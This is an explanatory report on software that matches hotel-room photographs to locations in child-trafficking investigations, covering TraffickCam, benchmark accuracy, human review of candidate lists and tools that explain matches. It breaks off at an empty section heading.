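# Human Checking of Automated Image Matches in Criminal Investigations

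## How an image match is made and who checks it

Image-matching software compares a photograph from an investigation with a large database and returns the stored images that resemble it most. Police forces and child-protection organisations use such software on faces, fingerprints, known images of child abuse and the interiors of hotel rooms. Each result is a suggestion, and a person is supposed to check it before anyone visits a suspect's home or makes an arrest. That check is the main safeguard against the software's mistakes, but it involves several different jobs, and someone can do one of them well while nobody does the others.

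Sex traffickers advertise victims online with photographs, many of which show a hotel room. Recognising the room links the victim to a place. *Indexing Open Imagery to Create Tools to Fight Sex Trafficking* (Stylianou, Norling-Ruggles and colleagues, 2015) reports that investigators said they mostly searched by hand through the hotels in an area or tried Google's search by image. According to Global Sisters Report, employees of a St. Louis meeting-planning firm, who saw hundreds of hotels a year, found that they could name some of the hotels in the advertisements. Abby Stylianou, then a graduate student in computer vision, set out to do the same with software. Her work led to TraffickCam, which combines a phone app for travellers with a search engine for investigators. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) run the searches. NCMEC is a private US nonprofit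 that Congress has designated to help police find missing and exploited children.

### One query through TraffickCam

Snow (2025) described a real search to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Melissa Snow*. A 17-year-old from Ohio had gone missing, and NCMEC found an active escort advertisement, posted in California, that appeared to show her. NCMEC used an image from the advertisement as the query image, the photograph that goes into the search.

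The analyst begins by erasing the victim from the picture. *TraffickCam* (Stylianou, Schreier and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which this happens on the investigator's own computer, so the sensitive part of the picture never reaches the server. Stylianou told Fields, a reporter for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that the first reason for this is to keep the victim's image from travelling back and forth across the internet.

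Erasing the victim from a photograph leaves a hole, often a big one, since the victim is usually the subject. A block of solid colour can distort the match, a problem that *Evaluation of Image Inpainting for Classification and Retrieval* (Black, Keshavarz and Souvenir, 2020) examined. Software therefore fills the hole with predicted background, which engineers call in-painting. A follow-up paper, *Evaluation of Inpainting and Augmentation for Censored Image Queries* (Black, Keshavarz and Souvenir, 2021), found that modern in-painting worked better than adapting the network's training data to censored pictures. When someone later compares the images, a lamp or a stripe of wallpaper inside the filled area is not evidence about the room, because the software invented it.

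A neural network then converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar pictures get similar lists. In 2017 Stylianou and colleagues used 2,048 numbers per image. Nobody chooses what each number stands for. The numbers come out of training, which works on photographs in threes: an anchor *a*, a second photograph *p* from the same hotel, and a photograph *n* from a different hotel. For each trio the training program computes a penalty,

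$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(a,p) - d(a,n)\big)$$

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.2, a same-hotel distance of 0.5 and a different-hotel distance of 0.6, the penalty is 0.1, and the program adjusts the network to shrink it. The penalty reaches zero once the wrong hotel lies at least 0.2 farther away than the right one. For the 2017 version, Stylianou and colleagues trained on 152,464 images from 13,246 hotels. They took only hotels with photographs from both travellers and commercial sources, so that a brochure shot and a dim phone picture of the same hotel would end up close together.

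To search, the software computes a similarity score between the query's embedding and those in the database. Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *Hotels-50K*, ranked images by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

$$\cos(q,r) = \frac{q \cdot r}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

In a simplified example with three numbers per image, the query is (3, 4, 0) and two database images are (4, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 4). Each is a vector of length 5. The first image scores (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96 and the second scores (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48, so the first ranks higher.

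The score depends only on the two pictures being compared, not on how many other rooms look the same, so a score of 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the hotel is right. If forty branches of a chain share the same fittings, all forty can score around 0.96, but at most one is the hotel in the photograph.

The software sorts the database by score and returns the top results as a candidate list. Researchers evaluate these lists by top-K accuracy, the share of test queries for which a correct result appears among the first K candidates. If the right hotel appears in the first ten for 480 of 1,000 queries, top-10 accuracy is 48%. Published figures vary widely with the method and the test. *Plug to Place* (2025), a paper on locating rooms from their electrical sockets, cites nearly 80% top-1 accuracy for one method on one dataset. These figures measure only the software's performance. An analyst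 can still miss the correct hotel by scrolling past it, or by stopping at position 20 when it is in position 60.

In the Ohio case, the search returned several results with the same bathroom countertops, vessel sinks and towel holders, all typical of one hotel chain. From these, Snow and her colleagues could identify the chain but not the hotel. They then narrowed the search to the places where the advertisements had offered the girl, and found what Snow called an exact match for a hotel there. NCMEC passed this to the police, and the girl was safe 46 days after she went missing.

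The area filter did much of the narrowing here, which is normal. Investigators often know a lot about where a picture comes from before they search, as Stylianou and colleagues noted in 2015, and Stylianou's lab at Saint Louis University now lists geographically constrained retrieval among its research results. The filter has two drawbacks. Once an analyst filters by city, every remaining candidate is in that city, so the city is not separate evidence for any of them. The filter can also exclude the right hotel if the advertised location is false. Snow testified that traffickers change the images, locations and phone numbers in their advertisements to avoid detection.

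Analysts can also open the other photographs of a candidate hotel. The stored image that put the hotel on the list may show the bathroom or a different class of room, so a reviewer who judges by that image alone can reject the correct hotel.

### Where the database comes from

TraffickCam's photographs come from travellers who use the app and from travel websites such as Expedia and TripAdvisor, according to Stylianou, Brachman and colleagues (2024), in *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications*. In the 2017 version of the app, travellers picked their hotel from a list of nearby ones, gave the room number and took up to four pictures. The phone sent its GPS position so that the system could confirm it was at the hotel. Stylianou and colleagues added this step because uploads could be malicious or mistaken. It guards against photographs being stored under the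 wrong hotel's name, an error that no visual comparison can catch. An analyst could correctly conclude that two pictures show the same room and still send the police to the wrong address.

Travellers' photographs are more useful than those from travel websites, which show the nicest rooms in professional light. Travellers' pictures include luggage, odd angles and poor lighting, so they look more like the pictures in a case file. They also build up a dated record of a hotel's appearance. But in October 2017, when the database held over 2.85 million images of more than 254,000 hotels, travellers had photographed nearly 27,000 of those hotels, or roughly one in nine. Coverage is also unhelpfully uneven, because travellers send more pictures from tourist destinations than from roadside motels, as Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues reported in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition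 Dataset*.

The database has grown since. Shortly before the 2023 Super Bowl, Global Sisters Report put it at 12 million images of about 500,000 hotels. Hoodline's *St. Louis Travel App Turns Hotel Snapshots Into Predator-Hunting Ammo* (2026), an AI-assisted local news item, cites the television station FOX2 for a figure of more than 130 million. This much larger figure is second-hand, and the article does not separate travellers' photographs from commercial ones.

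### Ranked lists and alerts

TraffickCam gives the analyst a ranked list. Other systems report a result only when its score passes a threshold that the operator sets in advance. Grother, who evaluates face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the two approaches in slides from 2025. His example search produces eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. Under an "investigation" policy, a person reviews up to eight of them. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the top candidate and leaves out the second, which scored 2.998. Engineers call it "lights out" operation when the system treats the returned result as correct without human review.

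Many face-search systems combine two settings, one for how many top matches to return and one for how similar a face must be to get onto the list. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) described both in an October 2025 report.

The choice between a threshold and a pure ranking affects what the reviewer has to decide. A false match is a wrong candidate that someone accepts as correct, and a missed match is a correct one that the software fails to return or the reviewer fails to recognise. Raising a threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and it allows the search to return nothing. A pure ranking always returns candidates, even when the right hotel is not in the database. The reviewer then has to reject them all, although many of the rooms look plausible.

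Thresholds do not remove the need for human review either. In its face-search tests, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to tell a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide.

### Comparing, corroborating and acting

Reviewers compare the query image with each candidate to judge whether they show the same hotel. This is difficult because the software selects the most similar images in the database, so even the wrong candidates resemble the query. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, and they see the software's ranked suggestions before they have formed a view.

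Matching features can also be weaker evidence than they appear. In another search that Snow described, the query and a stored photograph shared a distinctive bedspread, an unusually coloured accent wall and wood or panelled flooring, which pointed to a hotel in Pennsylvania. If a hotel chain orders bedspread, paint and flooring as a package, the three matches are closer to one piece of evidence than three, so the reviewer needs to know whether the features were chosen together.

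Corroboration is evidence for the match from outside the image comparison, such as a guest register, a phone's location, or a clerk who remembers the guest. Looking at the two pictures again, or asking a colleague to look, repeats the comparison, which may catch a mistake but cannot distinguish between two hotels with identical rooms.

The police decide whether to act. Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, told a Senate subcommittee that NCMEC began tracking more than 11,000 new cases of child sexual exploitation in 2025 and referred more than 9,400 to law enforcement. These cases involve many kinds of clues, including hotel rooms. In one case, analysts saw a logo on a boy's sports uniform, traced it to a middle school in Oklahoma and found a possible name. Local police identified and safeguarded the boy within hours of the referral.

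Such a possibility is a lead, information that justifies further enquiry but not, by itself, an arrest or a charge. A hotel match can also be used as evidence in court, which the designers anticipated from the start. Stylianou and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a matched room can show that a victim was in another state, and this can change which laws apply to the trafficker. A room photographed before a known renovation can also show that the victim was a minor at the time. These uses need much more certainty than a lead does, because a wrong match used as evidence can help convict someone, while a wrong lead may only waste officers' time and perhaps disturb a stranger.

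### How rooms differ from faces and fingerprints

Face and fingerprint searches share this structure. In a NIST test, for instance, fingerprint software had to return a candidate list for each of 5,257 single-finger probes from the US Department of Defense. Most of what researchers know about human checking comes from faces and fingerprints, so it matters how matching rooms differs from matching those.

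A renovation can change a hotel room much faster than age changes a face. Kamath and colleagues show two photographs from one hotel, taken before and after a renovation, in which the only shared feature is a wall-mounted lamp. Nearly everything else in either photograph looks more like a different hotel in the same chain. Renovation can also make different hotels look alike. Stylianou told Global Sisters Report that Motel 6 had renovated all its US motels to look exactly the same, so a scratch on a lamp might be the only thing that distinguishes one from another.

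Because a hotel has many rooms, an analyst usually compares one room with photographs of a different room that may be in the same building. The headboards may match while the artwork differs and the furniture stands against different walls. Stylianou and colleagues gave this variation as the reason that methods for recognising landmarks, which rely on a fixed arrangement of parts, do not carry over to hotels. It also makes it harder for a reviewer to rule out a hotel, because two rooms that clearly differ may be on the same corridor, whereas two fingerprints that clearly differ come from different fingers. A dis­tinctive detail such as a scratch on a lamp helps only if a traveller photographed that very room.

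### Who may search

Access to TraffickCam has narrowed. In 2017 Stylianou and colleagues described a portal open to police officers once the project had verified that they worked on sex trafficking cases. By 2021 Kamath and colleagues wrote that the search tools were available only at NCMEC, which works only on cases that involve minors. Snow confirmed in December 2025 that only NCMEC has access to the search feature. Imaging for Good, the nonprofit that operates TraffickCam, donates that access. Police officers now bring their photograph to NCMEC, where an analyst runs the search.

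The designers worry that a tool for locating people could be misused. Kamath and colleagues say authorities could use it against sex workers or undocumented immigrants photographed in hotels. Stylianou told Global Sisters Report that an aggrieved partner could use it to find an ex in hiding. The designers' precautions include monitoring software that flags unusual use or shared credentials, and they release only small portions of the data to other researchers. Global Sisters Report adds that the operators monitor every query and that the system does not use facial recognition. All of this is the project's own account. As described, the monitoring is meant to detect misuse, so it would not flag an honest analyst who picks the wrong hotel.

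These limits apply to one system, not to the technique in general. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses Based on a Single Interior*, reported on Raven, a commercial tool from Graylark Technologies that takes an interior photograph and returns a ranked list of properties. In the company's demonstrations, it finds short-term rentals, a private home in San Francisco and a hotel. The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have both bought access. Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, says it gives trafficking investigators "a location lead they can verify and pursue". With TraffickCam, an NCMEC analyst compares the pictures and a police force decides what to do about them, but a force that buys its own tool can leave both jobs to the same officer.

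## Benchmark tests of hotel-room matching across viewpoints

A reviewer can confirm the right hotel only if the software puts it on the candidate list. Researchers test the software with benchmarks, which are collections of photographs whose hotels they know. They hold some photographs back, submit them as queries and count how often the right hotel appears on the list. The query usually shows a different room from the stored pictures, or the same room from another angle, and was taken by a different person.

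### Hotels-50K

The main benchmark is Hotels-50K, which Stylianou and colleagues published in 2019. It has 1,027,871 images of 50,000 hotels around the world. Most come from travel websites, which supply an average of 19.5 pictures per hotel. Only 13,900 of the hotels also have pictures from TraffickCam users, about four each. For the other 72%, the software can use only advertising photographs.

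The 17,954 queries are all TraffickCam pictures, from 5,000 of the same hotels. Stylianou and colleagues made sure no app user had pictures in both the stored set and the queries, since two shots from one phone on one evening would be too easy to match. To imitate the erased victim, they also pasted person-shaped silhouettes over the queries in three sizes, the largest up to 85% of the picture's height. The table gives the top-K accuracy.

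| Silhouette over the query | Top-1 | Top-10 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 17.6% | 34.8% |
| Small | 7.1% | 16.4% | 33.1% |
| Medium | 5.9% | 14.1% | 29.9% |
| Large | 4.2% | 10.5% | 24.0% |

The medium row is probably the most realistic, because Stylianou and colleagues judged that it roughly matches the erased areas in real cases. A random guess among 50,000 hotels is right 0.002% of the time, so the network's 8.1% is about 4,000 times better than chance. Even so, an analyst who looked through the first 100 images would have had the right hotel in front of her in about 30% of searches. In the other 70%, the hotel was not among those images, so she could not have found it there however carefully she looked.

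The software was much better at recognising the chain than the hotel. Its first result came from the right chain for 42.5% of queries and from the right hotel for 8.1%. In the Ohio case, too, the search results made the chain clear but not the hotel. Stylianou and colleagues also tested two networks with no training on hotels, which put the right chain first for only 5% and 7% of queries but had it in the first five for 79%. They concluded that chains are easy to recognise. However, such a large increase from four extra results may be due more to a few big chains filling the lists than to any recognition of decor.

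These 2019 figures are for a network design from 2015, so they don't show how well current software performs. Later figures are hard to compare with them. *Plug to Place* cites a 2024 study by Herrmann and colleagues that reached over 95% top-50 accuracy on Hotels-50K using only two descriptions of an image's colours. Simple colour measures seem unlikely to beat a trained network by that much on the same test. The 2024 test was probably easier, for example because it used fewer hotels or because its stored pictures were more like the queries.

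### Hotel-ID and its competitions

In 2021 Kamath and colleagues released a smaller benchmark, Hotel-ID, for a public competition. Its 97,527 stored photographs cover 7,770 hotels and, like its 12,400 queries, all come from TraffickCam users. The task is easier than Hotels-50K because the software has less than a sixth as many hotels to choose from, and because the stored pictures have the same poor light and odd angles as the queries. A higher score on Hotel-ID therefore does not by itself show that the software is better.

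Kamath and colleagues tried four ways of training the same type of network:

| Training method | Top-1 | Top-10 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 49.3% | 68.8% | 84.8% |
| Selectively contrastive (trained on Hotels-50K) | 36.0% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| Easy-positive | 25.4% | 41.0% | 56.4% |
| Batch-all | 12.2% | 26.5% | 46.5% |

The classifier learns to choose from a fixed list of 7,770 hotels, while the other three methods learn embeddings that place pictures of the same hotel close together. The classifier scored much higher, but Kamath and colleagues doubted that it would work in practice. A real system covers hundreds of thousands of hotels, too many for the network's final layer, and the operator would have to retrain it whenever a hotel was added. With the other methods, the operator only has to compute embeddings for the new hotel's pictures.

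For this table, Kamath and colleagues searched with embeddings taken from inside the classifier, as they did with the other networks, so the classifier's advantage came from its training. But every hotel in the test was also in the training set, which is the situation that suits a classifier best.

The competition scored entries by mean average precision at five. Each team named five hotels per query and earned 1 point if the right one came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to 1/5, with nothing for a miss. The final score was the average over all queries. *Identifying Hotels* (Tomasoni, 2021) describes an entry that combined six networks and came 14th of 92 teams with 0.6164. A stronger entry, whose code is public as *kaggle hotel id 2021*, scored 0.7446 by combining several networks, the best of which scored 0.6962 on its own.

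This score can be turned into a range for top-1 accuracy. Call the share of queries with the right hotel in first place *p*. The remaining queries earn at most half a point each, so

$$0.7446 \le p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \ge 0.489.$$

The stronger entry therefore ranked the right hotel first for between 49% and 74% of queries. It found its five hotels by comparing embeddings, so a team could do well without a classifier's fixed list of answers at search time.

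Stylianou, Kamath and colleagues ran a second competition from March to May 2022. They told entrants that good methods might become part of NCMEC's search system.

### One room from two camera positions

Hotel benchmarks combine several difficulties, so they cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from camera angle alone. In *AirRoom*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating that effect. They loaded three-dimensional scans of real interiors into a simulator, stored one picture of each room, and took hundreds more from other positions to use as queries. Each room's furniture and wallpaper stayed the same between pictures.

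CVNet, an image-retrieval network and the older of the two general methods, picked the right room for only 12% to 17% of queries, depending on the collection of scans. DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose vision network, did so for 54% to 78%. The rooms were not hotel rooms, so these percentages do not apply directly to hotels. But they show that a change of camera position can be enough to make a capable network pick the wrong room when the database holds one picture per room and other rooms look similar.

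In the extreme case, two photographs of the same hotel room show none of the same things. In a 2019 paper on making TraffickCam's matches explainable, Stylianou and colleagues gave the example of one photograph that shows a room's bed and another that shows its bathroom. Neither software nor a person can establish that these two pictures belong together without other photographs of the same hotel. If the database holds only a picture of the bed, the hotel is effectively missing for an investigator whose evidence shows a sink.

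### Training on every pair or only the closest

The bed and the bathroom also cause trouble during training. For the penalty described earlier, someone has to decide which same-hotel photographs *p* to compare with the anchor *a*. The 2019 Hotels-50K network used all of them, a method called batch-all:

$$L_{\text{all}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{n}\max\big(0,\; m + d(a,p) - d(a,n)\big)$$

Easy-positive training uses only the same-hotel photograph that is already closest to the anchor. The version that Kamath and colleagues tested pairs it with the most similar photograph from a wrong hotel. In simplified form the penalty is

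$$L_{\text{easy}} = \max\big(0,\; m + \min_{p} d(a,p) - \min_{n} d(a,n)\big).$$

Suppose the anchor shows a bed. Another picture of a bed in the same hotel lies at distance 0.4, a picture of the hotel's bathroom at 1.1, and the nearest picture from a different hotel at 0.7. With a margin of 0.2, the bed pair adds no loss, because 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.7 is below zero. The bathroom pair adds a loss of 0.2 + 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.6. Batch-all training, unlike easy-positive training, therefore keeps adjusting the network until the bathroom and the bed are close together. Nothing visible in the pictures connects them, so the network can only do this by memorising those particular photographs, which does not help with hotels or views it has not memorised.

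Stylianou and colleagues reported that the change raised top-1 accuracy from about 8% to about 16%. However, they described the 16% as "on training data", while the 8% came from held-back queries, so the change may account for only part of the increase. Kamath and colleagues made a fairer comparison on Hotel-ID, where top-1 accuracy rose from 12.2% to 25.4% with the same network design and photographs.

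Easy-positive training does not force a network to represent a hotel's bathroom and bedroom similarly, so the network will usually match a bathroom photo to the right hotel only if the reference images include a bathroom there. When a hotel has four traveller pictures, whether any of them shows a bathroom is largely luck.

### Why landmark methods fail when furniture moves

Software that recognises landmarks often relies on geometry. It finds small distinctive points in two pictures, such as the corner of a window, and pairs up the ones that look alike. Then it checks whether a single change of camera position could account for the pairs, and discards the few accidental ones that do not fit. If a tourist photographs Notre-Dame, walks twenty metres to the left and photographs it again, the towers, the rose window and the doors all shift in the second picture by amounts that fit one new position.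 The method works very well for buildings because their parts do not move relative to one another.

Furniture can be arranged differently in different rooms of the same hotel. If the headboard stands to the left of the window in one room and opposite the window in the next, the points on the headboard imply one camera position and the points on the window imply another. The software finds no position that fits both, so it rejects the match even though the rooms are in the same hotel. A branch in another city with the same floor plan and furniture may pass the check, which would support the wrong hotel.

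Point matching still works on a single rigid object, such as a lamp or a framed print, and on two photographs of the same room. Yao and colleagues therefore used it last, after a coarser search had cut the candidates to two.

### Look-alikes, room types and renovations

Rooms in other branches of the same chain can keep the right hotel out of the top results. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the classifier's first result was an almost identical room, with very similar shelving, in another hotel of the same chain. None of their four methods put the right hotel in the first five results in that example. A reviewer checking the classifier's results in order would see the most convincing wrong match first, and the first five would not include the right hotel for comparison.

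In *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID*, Feizi, Casanova and colleagues (2022) reported that some identical photographs in the Hotels-50K data appeared under different hotels. Removing the duplicates cut the number of hotel entries from 50,000 to 45,438. A likely cause is that chains or booking sites use one publicity shot for several branches. A perfect match with such a picture does not identify a hotel, and the original benchmark sometimes scored the software as wrong for choosing one of two identical images.

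Feizi and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well networks handle hotels they were not trained on. They measured this with AUC, which is how often a pair of pictures from the same hotel gets a higher similarity score than a pair from different hotels. Pure guessing would give 50%. On Hotels-50K, their best method scored 96.1% for hotels in its training set, 94.3% for new hotels from familiar chains and 89.0% for new hotels from unfamiliar chains. On Hotel-ID, the same method's corresponding scores were 94.3%, 87.7% and 79.5%. So a network partly learns the look of particular chains, which helps it less with a chain that was not in its training set.

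A matching system can have an AUC of 89% and still have poor top-1 accuracy. That AUC means, roughly, that 11% of wrong pictures score higher than a typical right one, so in a database of a million images, about 110,000 would rank ahead of it. Real searches do better than this because only one of the hotel's pictures has to rank high.

Matching systems miss some pairs of photographs from the same hotel because the room types differ. One room has two beds and another has one, while a suite adds a sofa and a kitchenette. An embedding reflects everything in the picture, so a twin room can be closer to twin rooms in other hotels than to a suite in the same hotel. Advertising photographs make this worse because they tend to show the suite.

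After a renovation like the one that left only a wall lamp unchanged, a hotel's stored photographs still show the old look, so a search with a new photograph returns other hotels that have the new look. Hotels may also renovate only some rooms, so a reviewer who finds a modern room in a hotel's stored photographs cannot conclude that an old-fashioned room is in a different hotel.

Neither Hotels-50K nor Hotel-ID separates these causes in its results, but a newer benchmark, *OpenHotels*, would make this possible. Imaging for Good released it in 2026 with 253,597 stored images of 41,027 hotels. Every image has an upload date, and many have a room number. For one hotel, the queries include room 405 in 2016 and room 425 in 2021. Researchers could use such pairs to measure how accuracy falls over the years or from one room to another. The release includes trained models, among them a version of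 DINOv2, and instructions for scoring a system, but its description lists no accuracy figures.

### Small objects in a large picture

An embedding of the whole picture tends to give little weight to small distinguishing details, such as a scratch on a lamp. The TraffickCam network that Stylianou and colleagues described in 2019 represents the image as a 7-by-7 grid, computes 2,048 numbers for each cell, and averages the 49 results into one list. A lamp that fills one cell contributes about 2% of that average. Most of the rest comes from the bed, carpet and walls, which hotel chains standardise. A network can partly offset this by learning to respond strongly to distinctive objects.

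The obvious remedy is to compare objects one at a time. In their 2024 paper on the app's design, Stylianou and colleagues show two rooms that look alike as whole pictures, although their lamps, chairs and dressers clearly differ. They then tested a simple scheme in which software divides the photograph into small square patches and assigns each patch to the object that covers most of it. The software averages the patches of each object, predicts a hotel from each object separately, and chooses the hotel predicted for the most objects.

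Voting raised accuracy from 0.551 to 0.583. Stylianou and colleagues describe this as an improvement of over 11%, but their own figures give a gain of 3.2 percentage points, or about 6% of the starting value. They do not state how many photographs they tested, so readers cannot easily judge how much of the gain is noise. The voting method may also limit accuracy, because the votes for a bed, a chair, a desk and a curtain from a hotel chain's standard range can outnumber the vote for the one lamp that is unique to the building. Giving rare objects more weight might work better.

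*Plug to Place* describes a later method with a much larger gain, from a 2023 study by Bhavanasi and Stylianou. They trained a separate model for each type of object and combined the results. On the 2022 competition data, which covers 3,110 hotels, their method reached the top-1 figure of nearly 80% mentioned earlier, compared with 60% for a conventional network that used the full image. This is the strongest evidence so far for comparing objects, though 3,110 hotels is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in TraffickCam.

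Cropping an image too tightly around an object also loses information. Yao and colleagues point out that the same desk could stand in an office or a dining hall, and that the objects around it show which. Their method therefore enlarges each object's frame to include nearby objects. According to *Plug to Place*, Wazzan and colleagues found that a moderate amount of context helped people label objects and software find matches, while too much made ambiguous scenes harder.

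*Plug to Place* tests electrical sockets as a clue to a hotel's location. Socket shapes follow national standards, so one socket can rule out whole countries, however the room is decorated. The software processed 44,630 TraffickCam photographs and identified a socket type with at least 90% confidence in 1,212 of them. In 96% of those cases, the type fitted the hotel's country. Including less confident predictions raised the total to 2,366, of which 83% fitted. Only about a tenth of the photographs show a socket, and some of the pictures used to train the software also came from Hotels-50K, which may inflate the result slightly. A socket cannot distinguish between two motels in Ohio, but when one is visible it can show a reviewer that a convincing candidate is in the wrong country.

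### Erased victims, clutter and bad light

The largest silhouettes in Hotels-50K roughly halved top-1 accuracy. Silhouettes lower accuracy by hiding part of the room and by adding a shape that the network may treat as part of the scene. Training can reduce the second effect. When Stylianou and colleagues trained the network on pictures they had rotated, cropped, recoloured and covered with silhouettes, top-10 accuracy on the medium-masked queries rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. The same training made no real difference on unmasked queries.

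Advertising photographs cause a different problem because they look so unlike the queries. A network trained mostly on them can learn to rely on features that disappear in bad light. In a version of the experiment without the treated training pictures, adding travellers' photographs raised top-1 accuracy on unmasked queries from 4.7% to 8.1% and top-100 accuracy from 20.0% to 36.0%. Few other changes in the 2019 experiments helped as much, which is a good reason to use the app.

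None of these tests uses photographs from real cases, which Stylianou and colleagues considered too problematic to collect in large numbers. A traveller's photograph with a silhouette on top is a reasonable substitute, but it probably makes the task too easy, because the traveller was trying to photograph the room, while a trafficker photographs a person, often from close up, and records the room by accident. A silhouette from an unrelated picture also may not fall where a victim would be, which may well be on the bed, in front of the bedding and headboard that would identify the hotel.

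The benchmarks are harder than casework in one respect, because the software has to search every hotel in the benchmark without the area filter that analysts often apply. A worldwide top-100 accuracy of 30% therefore underestimates the accuracy for an analyst who can filter by the correct city.

### Hotels that are not in the database

Every query in Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID comes from a hotel that is already in the database. OpenHotels adds 25,045 hotels only as distractors, which makes the search harder, but its database also includes all 15,982 hotels in its queries. The "unseen" hotels of Feizi and colleagues were absent from the training data, but the database the software searched contained other pictures of them.

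An investigator has no guarantee that the right place is among the images searched. Feizi and colleagues note that hotel staff are now trained to spot trafficking, and that there has been a shift towards other accommodation, including Airbnb lets. The benchmarks do not measure how convincing the results look when the place is missing, so a reviewer cannot use them to estimate how often the right place is absent despite a plausible first result.

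Hotels missing from the database also lower the accuracy an analyst should expect. Suppose the database covers 70% of the places in a force's photographs, and the right hotel appears in the first 100 results for 30% of those places. Then only 21% of all searches would show the analyst the right hotel in the first 100 results. The 70% is invented for illustration, and a force would need records of its own past searches to estimate the real figure.

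AI agents that search the open web are not limited to a single database. *Neos* (2026), a paper on agents that alternate between searching and examining images, gives an example in which an agent must identify a Los Angeles hotel from one photograph of a kitchenette and one of a room. A reverse image search returns several Residence Inns, including one in Marina del Rey. The agent fetches pictures of that property and compares the floating shelves, cabinets, dishwasher and wall pattern. It then enlarges the television in the original photograph and finds the word "BONVOY", the name of Marriott's loyalty programme. Finally, it checks the name and location and answers Residence Inn Marina del Rey.

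This is close to how a careful analyst works, and it uses text that an embedding search would probably overlook. But the evidence is less specific than it seems. The word on the television points to a brand that many hotels share, the kitchen fittings may well be standard across that brand, and the question already included the city. One worked example also cannot show how often such an agent picks the wrong branch.

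### What an analyst would have to recognise

No analyst takes part in these tests, so a match can count as correct even if a person would see no resemblance between the pictures. For example, one picture may show the far side of the room, or the network may have responded to the carpet. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a correct match seems to rest on the carpet alone.

Stylianou and colleagues wrote in 2019 that if the software finds the right hotel but shows views in which the matching features are not obvious, investigators "are likely to miss this match". They called testing the whole process, including the investigator, an important next step. Until someone runs such a test, top-K accuracy is best read as an upper limit on how often an analyst who checks the first K results can find the hotel.

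## Tests of tools that help an analyst check a match

Engineers have built tools to help a person decide whether a candidate match is right, a step the benchmarks do not test. Some show which parts of two pictures the software found similar. Others check the match by a second method or estimate how likely it is to be wrong. The tests described here measured the tools' output, but not whether analysts made better decisions with them.

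### Heat maps of a similarity score

The 2019 TraffickCam network, as described earlier, averages the 49 cells of a grid into one embedding. Because an average is just a sum divided by a constant, software can split the similarity score back into one part per cell. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, used this to draw heat maps. Let *a*ₖ be the numbers in cell *k* of the query, *q* the query's embedding and *r* the stored picture's embedding. Then

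$$\cos(q,r) = \sum_{k=1}^{49} \frac{a_k \cdot r}{49\,\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

In a simplified example, the query has four cells with two numbers each, and the cells average to (4, 3). The stored picture's embedding is (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so the denominator is 4 × 5 × 5 = 100.

| Query cell | Numbers | Product with (3, 4) | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headboard | (8, 6) | 48 | 0.48 |
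| Wall | (4, 2) | 20 | 0.20 |
| Carpet | (0, 4) | 16 | 0.16 |
| Curtain | (4, 0) | 12 | 0.12 |

The parts add up to the full score of 0.96, and the headboard contributes half of it. The software colours each cell according to its part of the score, then smooths and resizes the grid to fit over the photograph. Swapping the two pictures produces a map for the stored one. In the TraffickCam version, blue marks the most important regions and red the least. Many heat maps use these colours the other way round, so an analyst without the key could misread the display.

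The map is too coarse to separate a scratch on a lamp from the lampshade and the wall behind it, because each cell covers about 146 by 110 pixels in a photograph of 1,024 by 768. The smoothing makes the map look more precise than it is.

A more serious limitation is that the map shows only support for the match. In this type of network the cell values are never below zero, so no cell can contribute a negative amount. If the two rooms have different armchairs, the armchair contributes little, much as a blank wall might. The map therefore doesn't help a reviewer find reasons to reject the candidate.

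Splitting the score also lets an analyst search by one region of the image. The analyst marks the bedspread, for example, and the software adds up the parts of the score that come from the marked cells and sorts the database by that sum. Stylianou and colleagues showed examples of this but gave no accuracy figures. This kind of search could suit an analyst who already knows which object in the room is unusual.

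### Colour-coding the matched regions

A heat map can highlight the headboard in one picture and the floor in the other without showing whether the network treated them as the same thing. In their 2019 paper on explaining TraffickCam's matches, Stylianou and colleagues tried a second display meant to show whether it had.

The software takes the 49 cells from each picture, which gives 98 lists of 2,048 numbers. It then runs principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the lists vary most. Each cell's positions along the top three directions set the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour. Cells with similar lists therefore get similar colours, whichever picture they come from.

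In both pictures of one pair, the display colored the curtains red, the floor green, and the headboard and wall light purple. In a second pair, the floors and sinks corresponded but the toilets did not. Both displays are consistent with what a person would say about the rooms.

The third pair had a high similarity score but came from two different hotels. The headboards were red in both pictures and looked alike. The bed linen and pillows in the query were green, as was the carpet in the other picture. The network had produced similar numbers for the bedding and the carpet. An analyst who sees this can discard the linen as evidence and ask whether the headboard is enough to identify the hotel, which it is not if the chain buys the same one for every branch.

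The colours don't show how much the linen and carpet added to the score, so the analyst cannot tell whether the match would have ranked high without them. The colours can also mislead, because three directions capture only some of the variation among 98 long lists. Two surfaces that differ in a direction the display leaves out can therefore share a colour. Software could show exact contributions instead by listing the largest terms in the score, which is a sum over all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairings of a query cell with a stored cell.

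### Whether the displays help or only persuade

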